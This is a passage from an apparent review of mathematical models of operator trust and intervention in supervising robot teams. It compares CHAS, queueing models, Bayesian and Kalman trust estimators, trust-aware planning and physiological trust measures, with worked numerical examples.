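Clare compared Nehme's model with CHAS on the faster OPS-USERS missions, in which prompts came every 30 or 45 seconds. Both models reproduced the lower average utilization with 45-second prompts, and their values for that condition fell within the 95% confidence interval of the data. With 30-second prompts, Nehme's model was more accurate, and CHAS overestimated utilization.

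This was a weak test of both models because the queueing model took its arrival and task times from the same experiment, and Clare had fitted CHAS to it. Average utilization can also be estimated from the arrival rate and task time alone. If three tasks arrive each minute and each takes nine seconds, an operator who keeps up is busy for 27 seconds in every 60, or 45% of the time. A model given both numbers should get the average roughly right, even if it is wrong about why the operator acts.

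The comparison left out area coverage, search tasks and replans, so it cannot show which model better predicts interventions. Clare recommends queueing models for separate tasks such as identifying targets, and CHAS for continuous measures such as area coverage and for the effects of trust. Clare also says CHAS helps a designer find the reasons behind an operator's behaviour. This depends on the fitted trust levels and delays being right, and the mission logs were not enough to establish that.

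The models also need different data. Wang and Kosowski say that system dynamics usually needs much less data than discrete event simulation, which requires whole distributions of arrival and task times. A designer may still find the larger data set easier to collect, because a simulator can log those times directly, while the most important quantities in CHAS, such as expected performance and the trust time constant, have to be inferred.

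### System dynamics models after CHAS

Wang and Kosowski rebuilt CHAS and obtained similar outputs from Clare's original inputs, which suggests that Clare described the equations well enough for others to use them. They ran no new missions, so their work does not test whether operators behave as the equations predict. No published study appears to have fitted CHAS to new operators or tested its predictions independently.

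Wang and Kosowski also rebuilt a later model by Fei Gao, who had led the work on the first rescue-robot model. The Performance and Attention with Low-task-loading (PAL) model, from Gao's 2016 MIT thesis, represents long missions in which the operator has little to do, a situation Clare had excluded from CHAS. PAL also uses a straight line for the effect of interventions on performance, while CHAS uses an S-shaped curve. The difference matters because many of CHAS's predictions about search tasks come from the steep middle of that curve.

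Wang and Kosowski recommend the trust and workload equations as a starting point for combat simulations, but warn that the settings come from particular experiments. They also note that the models they reviewed came almost entirely from one MIT group. CHAS, PAL and Nehme's model are therefore not three independent lines of evidence.

Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass also used system dynamics to model trust in *A System Dynamics Model for Human Trust in Automation* (2019). In some earlier models, trust depends on how fast the automation works, and in others on how reliable it is. Their model includes both, along with each person's trade-off between speed and accuracy. Someone who cares mainly about speed may rely on a fast aid that makes mistakes, while another person may prefer to do the work more slowly themselves.

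The researchers calibrated and evaluated the model with data from 33 people who used an automated aid to supervise a swarm of robots collecting targets. The simulation closely reproduced how often people relied on the aid and how many targets they collected. The reliance result is more relevant here because the operator decides whether to rely on the aid, whereas the number of targets also depends on the robots. But deciding whether to rely on an aid is different from deciding, without a prompt, that a schedule needs changing. Matching the overall reliance rate also does not show that the model correctly predicts when people rely on the aid.

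Including both speed and reliability in a model would suit OPS-USERS, where some operators lost trust when the scheduler left tasks unassigned. CHAS treats a scheduler that omits an urgent task the same as one that includes it if coverage is equal.

### Inferring trust from interventions

The best-known online model is the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo), which Xu and Dudek published in 2015. It is a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that assigns probabilities to the possible values of a hidden quantity, in this case trust, and updates them as evidence arrives.

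According to *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021), OPTIMo records at each step whether the robot succeeded and whether the person intervened. It can also take in a report that trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same, and occasionally a trust rating from 0 to 1. Hussein and colleagues explain that the model predicts a person's current trust from the robot's performance and the person's previous trust, and that interventions and ratings then help correct the prediction. Xu and Dudek fitted a separate model to each person.

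A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how this works. Suppose an operator's trust is either high or low, and the model gives high trust a probability of 70%. In any minute, an operator with high trust has a 10% chance of intervening, and one with low trust has a 40% chance. If the operator intervenes, the new probability of high trust is

(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 37%.

The chance of an intervention in the next minute also rises, from 19% to 29%. The same calculation can therefore estimate trust and predict the operator's next action, but the prediction is useful only if the assumed link between trust and interventions is correct.

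The link between trust and intervention would be difficult to specify for OPS-USERS because a replan can reflect either trust or distrust. An online model for this task would need to distinguish replans that follow a prompt from those that follow a search task, and record whether the operator accepted the new schedule.

*Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (2018) extends OPTIMo to planning for several robots. It combines OPTIMo's probabilities with Lee and Moray's time-series approach and accounts for the joint performance of the person and the robots. The model makes trust available to the software that plans the robots' movements, whereas CHAS uses simulated trust only to predict the operator's behaviour.

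Other researchers have questioned whether operators can judge performance well enough to base their trust on it. *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms* describes people who controlled robot swarms by hand, shared control with a search algorithm, or left the algorithm in charge. They tended to base their decisions on the swarm's physical characteristics because they could not clearly see its performance. In a related model by Nam and colleagues, trust depends on those characteristics and on earlier trust.

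In CHAS, the simulated operator perceives the coverage rate without error. This is a problem because a real operator might react to an odd-looking path within seconds, before the path visibly affects coverage.

Newer methods have also exceeded the early accuracy figures for Bayesian networks. *A Kalman estimation model of human trust in supervisory control* applies a Kalman filter, which repeatedly makes a forecast and corrects it with new evidence, to data from an earlier swarm experiment. The filter outperformed both a dynamic Bayesian network and a model based on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their actions.

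### Planning around trust

A robot that can estimate trust could also choose its actions to change it. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), by Chen and colleagues, does this with a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for choosing a sequence of actions when part of the situation is hidden. The robot infers the person's trust, predicts how each action would affect it, and picks the actions that should give the best team performance over time. It also needs an estimate of what a person will do at each level of trust.

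Chen and colleagues tested the method on a table-clearing task, with 201 people in a simulation and 20 working with a real robot. The robot first moved objects that would cause little harm if it dropped them, which built trust before it moved the riskier objects. It also sometimes failed on purpose so that trust would not become too high. Maximizing trust alone did not always give the best team performance.

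The result supports Clare's view that operators can trust automation too much, and the method measures the benefit in team performance. The robot's deliberate failures had the same purpose as the critical quotes in Clare's priming experiment. Such failures would be hard to justify in OPS-USERS, where they could distract an operator who is about to approve a missile launch. A scheduler could instead show its weaknesses early in the mission, for example by marking areas its plan will probably leave unsearched.

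### An update equation with different rates for gain and loss

CHAS uses the same time constant whether trust is rising or falling. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, let trust rise and fall at different rates. They asked 51 people to supervise a ring of robots searching for 30 survivors. Participants could change the ring's width with a slider. A wider ring searched faster but was less likely to confirm a survivor's position. Participants also did subtraction problems and reported whenever their trust rose or fell. If they made no report for 45 seconds, the simulation paused until they did.

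Except when trust is almost 0 or 100%, the model updates it with

T(k+1) = A × T(k) + B × P(k) + G.

T is trust in percentage points, and k is the number of seconds since the start. P is the recent rate at which the robots found survivors, minus half their average rate so far. A, B and G take one set of values when P is negative and another when it is zero or positive. In the model, the person is therefore disappointed when the recent rate falls below half the average. This is similar to how CHAS compares performance with what the person expected.

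Williams and colleagues sorted participants into three groups by how their trust changed. They called the largest, with 59% of participants, ambivalent. Another 33% were pessimistic, meaning that they lost trust faster than they gained it, and 8% were optimistic, with the reverse pattern. The pessimistic group has these coefficients:

| Recent performance | A | B | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the standard (P negative) | 0.988 | −2.72 | 0.932 |
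| At or above the standard | 0.997 | −4.78 | 0.275 |

Suppose a person in this group has 85% trust after five minutes, when the robots have found nine of the 30 survivors but none in the last two minutes. If P measures survivors as a share of the total, which gives trust a plausible speed, then

P = 0 − 0.3 / (2 × 300) = −0.0005

and trust one second later is

0.988 × 85 + (−2.72) × (−0.0005) + 0.932 = 84.91%.

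If the robots had instead found four of the nine in the last two minutes, P would be about 0.0006 and trust would rise to 85.02%. Trust therefore falls about five times as fast as it rises. This ratio is approximate because the published coefficients are rounded.

Almost all of the change in trust comes from switching between the two sets of coefficients. The term with P contributes only a few thousandths of a percentage point, and its negative sign means that better performance slightly lowers trust. Trust moves towards 78% during poor periods and about 91% during good ones, so a person with 60% trust would gain trust even while the robots found nothing. The equation describes how trust changes near its usual level but could not represent a collapse in trust.

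With a step of one second, the equation's time constant is 1 / (1 − A), which is about 83 seconds in a poor spell and 330 seconds in a good one. Clare's fitted values for CHAS were 60 seconds for the high-coverage missions and 410 for the average of all missions. The similar range is encouraging, but it does not confirm Clare's values because the two models compare trust with different measures of performance.

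Williams and colleagues fitted the model to each person's first full session and tested it on the second. Models fitted to groups had smaller maximum errors than a single model for everybody. The pessimistic and optimistic group models did better than models fitted to individuals, which the researchers attribute to people's trust changing differently in the two sessions. However, the comparison used the largest error among the people in each set, which probably favours small groups, and the optimistic group had only about four members. The change between sessions also suggests that CHAS settings fitted to an operator's first mission may not apply to the next.

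Larger studies have also found differences between populations. *Computational Modeling of the Dynamics of Human Trust during Human-Machine Interactions* reports significant effects of national culture and gender on trust in experiments with 581 and 333 people. Clare fitted CHAS mostly to data from MIT students, so its settings might differ for other operators even if its equations were correct.

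### Estimating trust from the body

Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, note that most models of how trust changes are conceptual and often have components that are difficult to measure. Recent studies try to solve this problem with body sensors, which, unlike repeated ratings, do not interrupt the operator.

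In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025), 12 people monitored an automated system that looked for troop movements in data from nine simulated satellites. The system was right 67% of the time in some sessions and 84% in others. Participants could check its conclusions and agree or disagree. They also suggested places for the satellites to photograph, which is somewhat like placing search tasks in OPS-USERS.

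Sensors recorded heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, brain activity and eye movements, and the software logged mouse clicks. Every 45 seconds, participants rated their trust on a slider, giving 2,304 ratings over four sessions. The researchers fitted the model to five of the six trials in each session and used it to predict the ratings in the sixth. On average, it accounted for 64% of the variation in those ratings, with a typical error of 13% of the scale.

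This is a stricter test than a fit to the same data, but the model had been fitted to other data from the same person on the same day. Some participants gave consistently high or low ratings, so part of the 64% may come from differences in how much people trust automation rather than from changes in each person's trust. The typical error ranged from 7% of the scale for one person to 21% for another. Rindfuss and colleagues say the next step is to test the model on new people. The model used about 320 predictors on average, so it would be much harder to set up than CHAS.

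Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues (2026), in *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*, used a similar satellite task but estimated trust from the brain's electrical activity alone. They compared three models. The first estimated trust at each moment independently. The second used linear equations and took earlier trust into account. The new model also took earlier trust into account, but allowed a nonlinear relationship between trust and brain activity.

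The new model's estimates correlated better with reported trust than those of either alternative. Its errors were significantly smaller than those of the model without memory, but not significantly smaller than the linear model's. The advantage over the model without memory is consistent with the idea in CHAS that trust carries over from one moment to the next, but it does not show which events change trust or how changes in trust affect interventions.

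### Predicting when an operator will step in

A model can be accurate about trust without being able to predict interventions. In several of the models, interventions are an input, either because the modeller sets how often they happen or because the software uses them to estimate trust.

| Model | Role of interventions or reliance | What researchers compared with people's data |
|---|---|---|
| Nehme's queueing model | The modeller sets their frequency | Average utilization, in Clare's comparison |
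| CHAS | Their rate follows from trust | Coverage, utilization, search tasks and replans |
| *A System Dynamics Model for Human Trust in Automation* | Reliance follows from trust and other factors | Reliance rate and targets collected |
| OPTIMo | Evidence about trust | Trust ratings and reliance |
| Williams and colleagues | The width of the ring follows from trust | Trust reports |
| Rindfuss and colleagues | Clicks are evidence about trust | Trust ratings |

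Williams and colleagues include an equation that predicts the width of the ring from trust, but they report errors only for trust. Rindfuss and colleagues and Qin and colleagues track individual people's trust over time but do not forecast what those people will do. OPTIMo and the method of Chen and colleagues are better suited to predicting an intervention because they link a person's hidden trust to individual actions. CHAS predicts when the average rate of interventions will change, but its predictions for replans were less accurate than a constant rate.

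Recent work on single robots suggests that a model may be able to predict interventions without estimating trust. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of remote control supervised simulated robots that were learning three tasks. Over about 2,000 attempts, robots made less progress just before a person took over than at other times, for every participant and every task.

In CHAS, a stall has to lower trust before the operator responds, so the simulated average operator takes minutes to react. If OPS-USERS operators react to stalls as directly as the people in *Q-OIL*, a model based on recent progress could predict their interventions sooner and with fewer hidden quantities. But four vehicles are harder to watch than one robot, so OPS-USERS operators may notice stalls later.

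The timing of an intervention is also a poor indicator of its value. In *Q-OIL*, the person's correction was better than the robot's action only 52 to 70% of the time, depending on the task. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of human-robot teams with fully autonomous ones in search and rescue. People helped by redirecting robots to cover ground better or cross difficult terrain, but some interventions were unnecessary or harmful. Both findings support Clare's decision to let human value added be negative.

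*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes software that monitors a robot exploring a tunnel-like environment. At each step, the software predicts whether an intervention would be useful and decides whether the robot should request one from its supervisor. It learned from 134 recorded missions by comparing the robot's progress on its own with its progress after a person had helped.

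Jiang and colleagues compared learned alerting software with simpler rules, one of which raises an alert when the robot has moved less than four centimetres in 12 seconds or explored no new area in 10 seconds. In simulations and a study with a physical robot, the learned software improved exploration and sent fewer unnecessary alerts. It also gave novices more support without making experts perform worse.

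A scheduler could similarly learn when a search task tends to improve coverage and suggest one at those times. It would also have to decide which of several vehicles needs help most, whereas Jiang and colleagues had only one robot.

The software's training may also overestimate how much people help, because it counts an intervention as helpful if the robot explores much more ground afterwards, even if the robot was about to recover by itself. A separate estimate of the robot's progress without help reduces this problem but does not remove it, because people may step in at moments that differ from the rest of the mission. Clare's comparison with an obedient operator measured what people add more directly, although it relied on a single mission. An OPS-USERS version could suggest a search task at some randomly chosen moments but not at others, then compare the ground covered in the next few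 minutes.
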